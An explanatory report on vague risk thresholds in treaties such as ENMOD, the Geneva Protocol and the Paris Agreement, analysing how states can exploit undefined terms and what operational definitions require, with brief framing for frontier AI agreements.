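# Undefined Risk Thresholds in Treaties: Whether Vagueness Enables Evasion, and What Frontier AI Agreements Need to Define

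## What is a risk threshold in a treaty, and what does it take to define one?

A risk threshold is the degree of danger or harm at which a treaty duty begins or a prohibition applies. Treaties need thresholds because many of the activities they govern are harmless in small amounts and dangerous in large ones. Some thresholds are numbers, but many are adjectives such as "significant", "severe" or "dangerous", which treaties often do not define. Lawyers have long argued about whether states use such words to evade their duties, and people who draft proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence now face the same problem.

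A treaty threshold can ban conduct, trigger a procedure or set a common goal. The UN's 1976 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) bans states from turning the environment into a weapon if the effects pass a certain level. The 1991 Espoo Convention, on environmental damage across borders, requires a party to assess an activity before authorising it if the activity is likely to have a "significant" harmful impact on a neighbour. Grandits (2023), in *Discretion in International Environmental Law*, notes that the Convention does not define "significant". Other treaties use a similar threshold to trigger a duty to notify. The 1992 UN climate convention sets the common goal of preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. The consequences of misreading a threshold depend on its function. A government that reads "significant" too narrowly skips an assessment it owed its neighbour,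 while one that misreads a ban may do what the treaty forbids. When a treaty sets only a common goal, it is hard to say that any single state has breached it.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same drafting question, because several proposals would attach duties or bans to a level of ability, such as being able to give real help with making weapons. In this report, training compute means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, used to estimate what an AI system can do.

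### Vagueness and what people confuse with it

A term is vague when it has borderline cases that its wording does not settle. "Significant" is one example. A leaking chemical plant near a border is clearly a significant danger to the neighboring country, and a garden shed clearly is not. A mid-sized quarry is a borderline case, and reading the word more closely will not settle it. As Grandits puts it, the people deciding must first work out what "significant" means and draw the line themselves.

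A term is ambiguous, rather than vague, when it has two distinct meanings, and the fix is to pick one. A fairly clear example is ENMOD's definition of an environmental modification technique, which relies on the phrase "deliberate manipulation of natural processes". Jarose found in *A Sleeping Giant*, a 2024 reinterpretation of the Convention, that even the drafting delegations disagreed about this phrase. Some thought it covered only futuristic technology. Others thought it also covered old and simple methods such as destroying forests, diverting rivers or contaminating water. Specifying an area or duration could not settle that dispute. The parties partly settled it at their 1992 review conference by agreeing that hostile use of herbicides can count as a technique if it meets the Convention's other criteria.

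Drafters also grant discretion on purpose. The World Heritage Convention obliges parties to take effective measures to protect their sites "in so far as possible, and as appropriate for each country". Grandits recounts that when armed conflict reached national parks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, this wording allowed the treaty's committee to recommend army support for the park rangers, a measure no drafter would have thought to list. She calls this implementing discretion, meaning that states choose the means but not the level of protection. She calls the freedom that vague words create interpretative discretion. Her two categories overlap, because drafters can choose a vague word in order to hand the decision to someone else. But letting a state choose its own measures is different from letting it decide whether it has a duty at all.

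Even a perfectly drafted threshold leaves scientific uncertainty about whether the facts meet it. If a treaty banned damage lasting thirty years or more, a commander could understand the rule completely and still not know how long a given contaminant will stay in the soil. Obregón Gieseken and Murphy (2023), legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), make a similar point in *The protection of the natural environment under international humanitarian law*. They argue that damage once thought too brief to count might qualify today, even under a thirty-year test, because scientists know more about how long contaminants persist. They add that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a warring party from taking precautions.

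### The parts of an operational definition

A definition is operational if two hostile governments could apply it separately and get the same answer. It has five parts, which a speed limit illustrates. The indicator is what officials measure, here the speed of a car. The measuring method is a calibrated radar gun. The cut-off value is 50 kilometres an hour. The decision-maker is a court, and the standard of proof is how sure the court must be before it convicts.

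A definition needs a measurement method as well as a cut-off, because without a method each side can use its own measurements. The indicator also needs care, because it is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger the rule addresses. For example, driving speed is a decent proxy for the risk of killing someone, but not on icy roads, where even slow driving can be dangerous.

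The decision-maker is the part of a threshold that international law most often lacks. A legislature can write "reasonable" into a statute and leave the courts to define it, but there is usually no court with compulsory jurisdiction over disputes between countries. Grandits calls the result "auto-interpretation", meaning that the states that wrote the vague rule also decide what it requires of them, and in environmental law a reviewing body seldom replaces their reading with its own. A vague threshold therefore tends to stay vague longer in a treaty than in a domestic statute.

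### The Environmental Modification Convention, part by part

ENMOD is a useful case because its negotiators partly succeeded in defining their threshold. Article I prohibits hostile use of environmental modification techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as a means of harming another party. During the talks, several delegations asked what those words meant. In April 1976 the American delegate offered rough definitions, and the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, which negotiated the text, adopted similar ones in a set of "Understandings". "Widespread" means an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. "Severe" means "serious or significant disruption or harm" to human life, resources or other assets.

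So two of the three words have an indicator with a unit, while "severe" is explained only by two more adjectives. The American delegate had spoken of "very serious" disruption, so the agreed wording seems to set a lower bar, but it is no easier to measure. The vagueness of "severe" matters because "or" joins the three words. Even if a state keeps the damage small and short, an accuser can still argue that it was severe. Damage over a large enough area meets this part of the test, but no area or duration is small enough to guarantee that a state is below it.

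The cut-offs are loose, since "several hundred" square kilometres could fairly mean 300 or 900. But they narrow a potentially unlimited disagreement to a factor of about three, which a drafter might well accept.

The Understandings give no method for measuring effects. They do not specify whether the affected area is all the land where soot falls or only the land where crops fail, or when to start counting the season. The negotiators did list phenomena, including earthquakes, tsunamis, cyclones and changes in ocean currents, and agreed that hostile use producing any of them would have, or could reasonably be expected to have, effects above the threshold. Nobody has to measure an area in these cases. But the list also includes "an upset in the ecological balance of a region", which needs a threshold of its own.

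The United Nations text offers two bodies that could decide whether a state has crossed the threshold. Any party can have the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, convene a Consultative Committee of Experts within a month. Every party may appoint an expert, and the committee circulates a summary of its factual findings along with all the views it heard. Its rules forbid voting on matters of substance, so it cannot rule that a state has crossed the threshold if a member dissents. A party can also complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. Five permanent members hold a veto there, and Jarose concedes that formal enforcement is unlikely when a major power caused the damage. A state needs "reason to believe" that another is in breach before it complains, and it should supply all possible evidence. The text does not specify how sure the Council must be before it finds a violation.

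The burning of Kuwait's oil wells in the 1990–91 Gulf War shows that a size cut-off alone may not settle whether a treaty applies. Soot covered more than half the country, roughly 8,000 square kilometres according to Obregón Gieseken and Murphy, which is far above the cut-off of "several hundred". Yet Laura Edgerton, a legal scholar cited by Jarose, concluded that the fires fell outside ENMOD because Iraq was not trying to change the climate and so had not "deliberately" manipulated natural processes. Her objection came from the ambiguity of the word "technique", not from the size of the affected area.

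The legal force of the Understandings is also somewhat uncertain, because they are in the negotiating record and not in the treaty. Jarose considers whether they are merely preparatory work or an instrument related to the treaty, and favours the second view because states have relied on them so often. An Italian delegate said in 1984 that they had virtually become part of the Convention. Argentina's conduct also supports this view. The United Nations treaty series entry *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987) records that Argentina refused to accept the 1976 draft, partly because of the Understandings, but joined in 1987 with a declaration adopting their definitions.

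Improving on them has proved harder. According to the UN disarmament office's reference page, *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, some states tried to clarify or delete the three-word clause during the negotiations and again at the review conferences, but never reached consensus. The parties have not held a review conference since 1992. The ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) reports that when the UN asked the parties in 2013 whether they wanted another, fewer than ten said yes.

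### The same words without the definitions

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which updated the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims, bans methods of warfare that are intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. The wording is almost the same as ENMOD's, but it uses "and" instead of "or", so damage must meet all three criteria before the ban applies. The Protocol does not define any of them, and its drafters could not borrow ENMOD's figures because the Understandings that contain those figures apply only to ENMOD.

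The gap is widest on duration. Obregón Gieseken and Murphy found that one working group at the negotiations spoke of "perhaps for ten years or more", while some delegates wanted a minimum of twenty or thirty years, and the conference took no official position. If a season is three months, ten years is forty times as long and thirty years is 120 times as long. Suppose an army deliberately poisons 500 square kilometres of a neighbour's wetland, which recovers after two years. Either the area or the duration would be enough under ENMOD, provided that poisoning counts as an environmental modification technique. The case would probably fail the Protocol's "long-term" requirement, though lawyers could argue either side.

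The ICRC has since interpreted "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres, because ENMOD's figure is the only legal definition of a similar term and any other number would be arbitrary. It interprets "long-term" as years, possibly ten to thirty, and "severe" as large-scale disruption of an ecosystem or large-scale harm to people's health or survival. These proposals are sensible, but the ICRC published them on its own authority and they do not bind states. The ICRC's *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* also acknowledge that the United States appears to be a persistent objector to the rule as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

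The missing definitions don't explain every difference between the two treaties. The Protocol's drafters set a high threshold partly because the ban is absolute, so no military necessity can justify damage above it. The Protocol also covers damage that an army merely expects, whereas ENMOD, on Jarose's reading, requires an intended change to the environment and actual harm. Marja Lehto, who reported on the subject for the UN's International Law Commission, defended the undefined rule in 2022, writing that it had proved effective since the Gulf War in preventing the catastrophes it was meant to address. This is weak evidence that an undefined threshold can be useful, since armies have other reasons not to cause such catastrophes.

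### Breach, evasion and honest disagreement

When a state seems to have ignored a threshold, at least four different things may have happened. Suppose a government floods 2,000 square kilometres of a neighbour's territory by manipulating a river system, and announces that it did so. This is an open breach, assuming the method counts as a technique under the treaty, and a sharper definition would add little. If the government instead blames the flood on rain, the breach is hidden, and the other parties lack verification, meaning a way to check whether a state keeps to the agreement.

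Now suppose its planners limit the flood to 250 square kilometres and ten weeks, and its lawyers argue that "several hundred" starts at 300, that a season lasts three months and that nothing severe occurred. They are exploiting an open reading. Evasion means deliberately escaping the purpose of an obligation, so it covers both this case and the hidden breach. It does not cover good-faith disagreement, such as the one among ENMOD's drafters over what a technique is.

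Exploiting a vague term may even be lawful, because compliance only means conduct that meets the obligation. If the lawyers are right about "several hundred", their government has complied. Precise rules can have the same problem. Grandits cites the whaling quotas of the 1960s, which were exact numbers but so high that whalers could kill tens of thousands of animals without breaking them. But vagueness also makes it harder for other states to see non-compliance.

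A cynical reading of a treaty and a sincere one can lead to identical conduct, so outsiders have to judge a state's motive from other evidence, such as whether it held its reading before it had a use for it and whether it applies that reading to its rivals. A government that argued for a narrow meaning of "technique" in 1976 and still does has some claim to good faith, and a much stronger one than a government that adopts that meaning a week after burning its neighbour's forests.

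## Why do governments leave thresholds undefined, and how could that help a state escape its duty?

Vague thresholds are usually deliberate. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) argues that negotiators generally choose imprecise wording because of domestic and international politics. Only some of their reasons are innocent, and the finished text seldom shows which prevailed.

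### Why negotiators choose vague words

Governments often leave thresholds undefined because their negotiators disagree and would rather have a vague treaty than none. The Ramsar Convention of 1971 obliges its parties to promote the "wise use" of wetlands but does not specify which uses are wise. Grandits found that Japan explains the term through education, tourism and primary industry, while other interpreters stress indigenous knowledge, poverty reduction or a balance between nature and the economy. She thinks none of these readings is wrong, because the drafters wanted very different states to join and start rethinking how they use wetlands. A strict definition would probably have kept some of them out.

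Precise treaty terms can deter governments from joining. *Agree to Disagree* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020), an economic study of vague environmental treaties, collects several reasons from earlier research. Precise duties tend to cost more to meet, leave less room to respond to surprises, and make breaches easier for other states to spot. Precise terms also show which states bear the costs. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set clear emission targets for the United States and none for China, and the United States never ratified it.

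Governments sometimes leave a threshold undefined because nobody knows where the danger begins, or because that point varies from place to place. The word "significant" in the Espoo Convention lets officials take the site into account, since the same discharge may be harmless in a fast river but ruin a small lake. Grandits adds that no list written in advance could cover every way an activity might harm the environment.

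But adaptability doesn't always require vagueness. Canfil's *Convergent Flexibility* (2026) separates vague terms, whose boundaries are unclear, from general terms, which cover a broad category. A ban on "any weapon that works by poisoning people" is general, and it clearly covers a new nerve agent. A ban on "excessively harmful chemicals" is vague, because lawyers could credibly read it either way. Canfil, who tested the idea on 450 legal professionals, argues that general wording closes loopholes while vague wording invites dispute. If he is right, states that want adaptability have better reason to use general terms than vague ones. The distinction helps less with thresholds of degree, though. A flood is clearly a type of environmental damage, but classifying it that way doesn't settle whether the damage is significant.

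The least innocent reason for leaving thresholds undefined is that governments want flexibility. They seldom admit this, but there is some evidence of it. During negotiations on the Convention on Migratory Species, a draft said that parties "shall" protect certain habitats. Grandits recounts that the United States and many other states pushed for "endeavour to" instead. Abbott and colleagues cite a US State Department manual that says very general undertakings without performance criteria frequently reflect an intent not to be legally bound.

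### Obligation, precision and delegation

How much freedom a vague word gives a state depends on the rest of the treaty. Abbott and colleagues describe international rules along three dimensions that can vary separately. Obligation means the rule legally binds the state. Precision means the rule makes clear what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means states have authorized a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rule.

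The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The 1985 Vienna Convention was equally binding, but it stated most of its commitments in general terms and had no independent authority behind it. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. ENMOD would probably rank high on obligation, in the middle on precision and low on delegation. Abbott and Snidal (2000) emphasise in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states often prefer such mixtures to full legalization.

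The effect of a vague treaty term depends on whether states have delegated its interpretation to a court. If they have, vagueness gives the court power. The competition rules of the European Economic Community were mostly imprecise at first, but the European courts, the Commission and the Council gradually built them into a detailed body of law. At the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States demanded precise definitions of each crime to limit the court's authority. Without a court, states interpret the terms themselves, and there is no legislature to overturn a self-serving reading.

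A general rule can be stricter than a precise one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers normally travel at 50 mph and take "slowly" to mean 10 mph below normal, so a "drive slowly" sign slows them down more than a 55 mph limit. But Abbott and colleagues expect that if no outside body interprets a general rule, states will usually have an opportunity to deliberately interpret it in their own interest.

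In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a matter of cost. He calls a law a rule if lawmakers give it content before people act, and a standard if an adjudicator does so afterwards. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards tend to cost more to use because people must work out what the law requires before acting, and adjudicators must do the same when judging past conduct.

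Rules are therefore worth their higher drafting cost when a question comes up often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $10 million to write and $0.1 million each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million per use. The totals are equal at ten uses. At two uses the standard is cheaper, at $3 million against $10.2 million, and at a hundred uses the rule is cheaper, at $20 million against $101 million. On this reasoning, governments may leave a ban on environmental warfare vague simply to save money, because such warfare is rare. The case for defining a duty to assess industrial projects near borders is stronger, because that duty comes up much more often.

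In Kaplow's account, however, an adjudicator gives a standard its content, and many treaties have no adjudicator. The negotiators avoid the work of writing a rule, but nobody supplies the missing content later. The burden falls on states that suffer harm and cannot show that it was unlawful.

### A model of negotiated vagueness

Kassab and Zaki built a game-theoretic model in which countries negotiate how precise a pollution treaty should be. A moderator speaks for the treaty as a whole. Each country has a representative, who negotiates and later proposes a national policy, and a "pivotal agent" (roughly the median voter), who decides whether to ratify.

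Each country also has an institutional capacity, λ, which the other countries cannot see during the talks. If a country makes an effort *p*, it cuts pollution by *p* + λ. Each unit of pollution cut brings every country a benefit *b*, and *c* sets how steeply the cost rises with effort. A country acting alone would choose an effort of *b/c*. If *n* countries ratify and each takes the others' benefits into account, the best effort is *nb/c*, *n* times as large.

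The treaty's precision, *a*, runs from 0 (completely vague) to 1 (completely precise). The representative wants to please voters at home, who prefer the go-it-alone effort, but also loses reputation if the country's cut differs from the average cooperative one. The weight on reputation is *r*, and precision multiplies it. The representative's best proposal is

*p* = (1 − γ) × (*b/c*) + γ × (*nb/c*) − γλ, where γ = *ar* / (1 + *ar*).

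γ measures how far the treaty changes a country's effort from what it would have been anyway. In an invented example with ten members, *b/c* = 1 and a country of average capacity (λ = 0), the country would make an effort of 1 alone, while full cooperation would require 10. Under a completely vague treaty, its effort stays at 1. Under a completely precise one, its effort rises to 5.5 if *r* is 1, but only to about 1.8 if *r* is 0.1. A half-precise treaty would raise effort to 4 if *r* is 1, so a country that cares about its reputation can do more under a half-precise treaty than a country that cares little does under a completely precise one.

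Precision can either raise or lower membership. For a given number of members, only countries whose capacity falls within a certain range benefit from joining, and quadrupling γ halves the width of that range. But countries also join to raise the standard for everyone else, and this motive is stronger when the text is precise enough to make the others comply. Kassab and Zaki conclude that precision brings in more members when most of the negotiating states have high capacity. It drives states away when most have low capacity or when capacity is evenly spread. In the evenly spread case, they also find that a moderator who worries more about visible non-compliance should prefer a vaguer treaty, since breaches of a vague text are harder to see.

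I would treat the membership result with caution.

In a solo draft from the same year, also called *Agree to Disagree*, Kassab (2020) reached the opposite conclusion for groups made up mostly of low-capacity states. The link between precision and compliance is firmer, but it is close to an assumption, because the model multiplies the loss of reputation by the treaty's precision. The model also assumes that countries can observe or infer each other's results once the treaty is running, so none can cheat in secret. It further assumes that all countries value a cleaner environment equally, which excludes states that join a treaty planning to violate it.

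### Honest confusion or shallow promises

Kassab and Zaki's representatives calculate every departure from the treaty. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) instead assume that states generally tend to comply, because governments have limited time to keep reweighing the advantages and disadvantages, officials follow established rules, and states need not join treaties that conflict with their interests. When a state does fall short, they think ambiguous language or limited capacity is often the cause, and that deliberate cheating usually is not. They would therefore clarify the text and help the state comply. They regard sanctions as burdensome, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

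They admit that nobody can prove the assumption, and they ask how anyone would score the record of Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan.

In their 1996 reply, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance is often high because treaties require little. They care about depth, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If factory closures are going to cut a country's emissions by 10 per cent anyway, a treaty requiring a 5 per cent cut will have perfect compliance and no effect. Chayes and Chayes themselves give an example in a footnote, where they blame the crash in whale numbers on quotas that were too high. Deeper commitments create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

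Vague thresholds make this dispute harder to settle, because a state can interpret its duty narrowly and then comply with that interpretation. A partial test is whether the state's errors all favor it. An honestly confused government should sometimes do more than it owes or accept a reading that hurts it, so confusion is a poor explanation for mistakes that always save it money.

Even on Chayes and Chayes's account, vagueness can help a government that wants to evade its duty. They observe that officials who oppose a treaty usually argue over what its words mean, and that anyone who advocates outright violation has a heavy burden of persuasion. When a threshold is vague, those officials can present the conduct they want as permitted by the treaty, and colleagues who would never approve a breach may agree to it.

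### How a state can use a vague threshold

Suppose a treaty obliges each party to warn its neighbours before starting any activity likely to cause "significant" harm across the border. An upstream government wants to open a chemical plant, and its scientists privately expect the discharge to kill a tenth of the fish downstream. Any state with a similar duty could take each step in this hypothetical case.

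The government decides for itself whether the harm is significant. Its lawyers conclude that losing a tenth of the fish is not significant. No outside body reviews that conclusion, so in practice the duty to warn never arises.

The state then stays silent, because if it published its reasoning, its neighbours could dispute it or cite it when they wanted to build their own plants. Staying silent works particularly well when the duty is to notify, because the state itself decides whether the threshold applies, and therefore whether anyone else hears about the plant.

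If dead fish expose the plant, the government can contest its classification, for example by arguing that it is an extension of an old plant and therefore not a new "activity". The argument over Kuwait's oil fires was similarly about whether burning the wells was a "technique" at all. Defining "significant" with a number would not rebut this defence.

The government can also shift the threshold over time. When it plans a second plant that will kill 15 per cent of the fish, it cites the first as proof that such losses are normal. This argument has some legal force, because treaty interpretation takes account of later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. Neighbours who never objected to the first plant may find it harder to object to the second.

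A definition would block some of these moves. If the treaty set the threshold at 5 per cent of the fish and had a joint commission count them, the government could no longer call the loss of a tenth insignificant or gradually raise the level it treats as significant. It could still hide the plant, or split it into two plants that each kill 4 per cent.

### When a definition changes the calculation

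A simple formula shows when a definition is likely to deter a government that is weighing up whether to cross a threshold:

expected cost of crossing = chance of detection × chance that others judge it a breach × sanction

The sanction includes everything the state would lose if found in breach, such as trade, reputation or cooperation from others. In this invented example, those losses total 100 units, and crossing the threshold would gain the state 30. A definition raises the chance of a breach finding from 20 to 80 per cent and changes nothing else. The table gives the expected loss with and without a definition.

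| | Vague threshold | Defined threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Poor detection (5%) | 1 | 4 |
| Good detection (90%) | 18 | 72 |

The definition quadruples the expected sanction in both rows, but where detection is poor this adds only 3 units, and the state still gains by crossing the threshold. Even if the definition made a breach finding certain, the expected sanction there would be only 5. Detection has to reach 37.5 per cent before the expected sanction under the defined threshold matches the gain, while under the vague threshold it never exceeds 20, which is too low even with perfect detection. A larger sanction could make up for the vagueness, but it would have to be about 167 units at 90 per cent detection.

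A definition may also improve detection a little, because inspectors who know what to measure can look for it, but it won't help them inspect a building they don't know about.

A published cut-off also makes it safer for a state to cause harm just below the line. Under a vague threshold, other states might still call that harm a breach. A fixed number removes almost all of that risk, so a calculating government will go right up to the limit. Drafters who choose a number should therefore set it some way below the point where they think the real danger begins.

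## What happened to the climate treaty's undefined "dangerous" interference?

Probably the best-known undefined threshold in international law is in Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which governments adopted in 1992. The UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* gives the ultimate objective as stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". "Anthropogenic" means caused by people. The world should reach that level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain safe and economies to develop sustainably. But the article gives no concentration, temperature or date. Article 1 defines "adverse effects" as changes with "significant deleterious effects" on ecosystems, economies or human welfare, but leaves "significant" undefined.

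### Why the drafters chose no number

The drafters had several proposed limits on warming to choose from. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a 2005 history of the clause by Oppenheimer and Petsonk, goes back to 1979, when the economist William Nordhaus suggested keeping warming within 2°C. That was roughly the warmest that scientists thought the climate had been since the last ice age, but Nordhaus called his own proposal "deeply unsatisfactory". About a decade later, an international advisory group proposed a limit of 0.1°C per decade, and further work added a cap of one or two degrees on total warming.

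The Austrian delegation introduced the long-term objective at a 1990 conference in Geneva because the ozone treaties had no measurable long-term target for the atmosphere, and it wanted the climate treaty to have one. The climate convention did set an atmospheric target, but its drafters put off choosing a value and a timetable. The convention also asked industrialised countries only to "aim at" returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, whereas the Montreal Protocol had set exact cuts in the production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

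Some of the delay came from real uncertainty rather than evasion. Until 1988 nobody had published a simulation that followed the climate as emissions changed over time, so negotiators knew little about where different emission paths would lead. Better models would not have settled the matter, because people also disagree about which losses are dangerous. Oppenheimer and Petsonk compare coral reefs, which another degree or two of warming might destroy, with the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose disintegration might take about 2°C of warming around Antarctica or about 10°C. A tourist island and an inland grain exporter could agree on the science and still want different limits. According to the abstract of *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, examples like these suggest limits anywhere from 1 to 4°C.

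The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, declined in 2001 to define "dangerous" because it thought this was outside its legal remit. The IPCC (2007) later said that the interpretation of Article 2 changes with scientific knowledge, social values and political priorities.

Self-interest also kept the number out. By 2002, discussion of Article 2 at the UN talks had stalled. China and the G77, a bloc of developing countries, objected to anything that might lead to caps on their emissions, and the United States joined them in calling the discussion "premature". *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025) counts manipulating how an issue is "framed, scoped, and defined" as one form of obstruction. Refusing to discuss the number seems close to that, and it is the best evidence that some governments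 valued the vagueness for the freedom it gave them. Still, the missing number did not prevent precise duties. Industrialised countries had already accepted legally binding emission limits at Kyoto in 1997, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels.

### How "dangerous" became 2°C and then 1.5°C

Governments put a number on "dangerous" at Cancún in 2010, when the parties agreed to hold the rise in global average temperature below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to review whether 1.5°C would be a better limit. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, called the 2°C limit a "fully political target" that was no longer simply a scientific indicator.

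The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the existing 2°C figure and added a lower one. It aims to hold warming to "well below 2°C" while "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Rajamani (2024), in *Interpreting the Paris Agreement in its Normative Environment*, describes how the emphasis then shifted toward 1.5°C. In 2018 the IPCC reported noticeable differences between the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and in 2021 the parties resolved at Glasgow to pursue the lower limit.

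These numbers supplied two of the five parts of an operational definition, an indicator and a cut-off. The parties also replaced the indicator in Article 2, greenhouse gas concentration, with temperature. Oppenheimer and Petsonk thought concentration was the better regulatory tool because it fluctuates less and temperature lags behind it. The parties did not specify how to measure temperature.

### What the numbers leave open

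The Paris Agreement does not define "pre-industrial". Scientists normally use the average for 1850–1900, the earliest period with enough thermometer readings, although factories were burning coal long before then. The choice of baseline matters because the world is now close to the limit, and the IPCC estimated in 2021 that it had already warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900, with a wide margin of error.

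The Agreement doesn't specify a period over which to average temperatures either. Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, citing the EU's Copernicus climate service, puts September 2026 at 1.63°C above pre-industrial levels. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* puts long-term warming at roughly 1.4°C. For 2024 as a whole, Copernicus calculated 1.60°C and NASA 1.47°C, because they combine temperature records differently.

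| Period and method | Warming | Past 1.5°C? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026, Copernicus | 1.63°C | Yes |
| The year 2024, Copernicus | 1.60°C | Yes |
| The year 2024, NASA | 1.47°C | No |
| Long-term warming since 1850–1900 | roughly 1.4°C | No |
| Long-term warming since 1750 | roughly 1.5°C | Borderline |

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sensibly averages temperatures over several decades, since one hot year may be due in large part to natural swings such as El Niño. But if parties use a twenty-year average centred on this year, they will have to wait about ten years for the last of the data or rely on a forecast.

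It is also unclear whether the Paris goal allows warming to pass 1.5°C and then return. In October 2026 UNEP concluded that an overshoot of more than 0.1°C is now unavoidable. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), even the lowest path UNEP still considers possible would peak at about 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century. UNEP gives that path about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100, and still regards it as aligned with the Paris goal. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) adds that the return would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of emissions at 2024 levels.

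A government could use this reading to put off cuts by promising removals later, and nobody could prove the promise false for decades.

The change of path also shrank the measured emissions gap. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's reprint of UNEP's summary, puts the 2035 gap at 25 billion tonnes against the old 1.5°C path, 16 billion against the new overshoot path and 6 billion against a path that stays below 2°C. All three figures assume that countries fully carry out their pledges, including those that depend on outside support. UNEP had a good reason to drop the old path, which assumed that cuts began in 2020, but a government that wants to report a smaller gap can now cite a different reading of the same goal.

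### A limit for the world, but no share for any country

The larger problem is that a global temperature limit does not specify how much each state must cut its emissions. Suppose ten countries must cut emissions by a total of 100 units. An equal split would give each country 10 units, while a split by past emissions might give one country 40 and another only 1. Both splits keep the world within the same limit, so a country can endorse 1.5°C and still argue for a split that requires it to cut very little.

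The Paris Agreement lets each country decide its own share of the effort. Every party must submit a pledge, called a "nationally determined contribution", every five years, but Rajamani explains that parties have no duty to achieve the targets in their pledges. Under the agreement, each new pledge "will" go beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". The agreement sets no number for that ambition, and each country explains for itself why it considers its pledge fair.

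Two international courts have tried to turn the shared goal into individual duties. In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion at the request of small island states. It interpreted states' duties under the law of the sea in light of the Paris temperature goal and the timeline for cutting emissions. It also held that states must exercise "stringent" due diligence to prevent greenhouse gases from polluting the sea. Due diligence requires a proper effort, so a state can fulfil this duty even if the harm still occurs.

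The International Court of Justice (ICJ) went further in July 2025, also in a non-binding advisory opinion. It called 1.5°C the "primary agreed temperature goal" of the Paris Agreement, relying on decisions the parties took in 2021 and 2023. It found that states have only limited discretion over their pledges, which must become more demanding over time and must each be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. States must also prepare their pledges with stringent due diligence, though how much a state must do depends on its historical emissions, level of development and national circumstances.

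Rajamani's 2026 article, *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, welcomes much of this result but doubts some of the reasoning. She was Vanuatu's outside counsel in the case, so she is a sympathetic critic. The Court treated the parties' decisions as an agreement on 1.5°C, but she notes that they also reaffirm the whole range from "well below 2°C" to 1.5°C. She suggests that the range is a safety net for states that fear the political fallout when the world passes 1.5°C.

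She also thinks the Court was wrong to interpret "will" as a command. Eleven of the nineteen provisions in the Agreement's article on emissions use "shall", which suggests that the drafters chose "will" on purpose. On her reading, parties are strongly expected, but not legally obliged, to make each pledge ambitious.

She concludes that the Court narrowed national discretion mainly on paper. The opinion makes the duties more precise, but no body in the Paris system may enforce them. Under the system's rules, the technical experts who review countries' reports may not judge whether a pledge is adequate. The compliance committee can act when a party misses certain procedural duties, such as submitting a pledge, and it had opened 171 such cases by April 2025. But it may not examine what a pledge contains. The five-yearly global stocktake considers only collective progress.

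States have changed little so far in response to the opinion. Rajamani found no reference to it in the decisions of the November 2025 climate conference, and only small island states mentioned it in their new pledges.

National courts can serve as the decision-maker the treaty lacks. In January 2026 the Hague District Court found that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully because its climate policy did not make a fair contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and it cited the ICJ in choosing that standard. The goal was no more precise than before, but a court with power over the government had decided what the goal required of it. This supports Abbott and colleagues' argument that the effect of imprecise wording depends on who interprets it, though a country without such a court or such claimants will not face similar pressure.

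### Would states cooperate if they knew where the danger began?

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a related question in the laboratory in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Each member of a ten-person group received ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In one version, every member lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. In another, players knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

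Under the known threshold, ten players can reach 150 if each gives 15 chips, which costs each of them €6. If the others do so, a player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents but loses €15. Under the uncertain threshold, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A player who gives a €1 chip then gets back 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the chip's direct payout, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group.

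The groups behaved much as these incentives predict. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, even when they were unsure how large it would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed.

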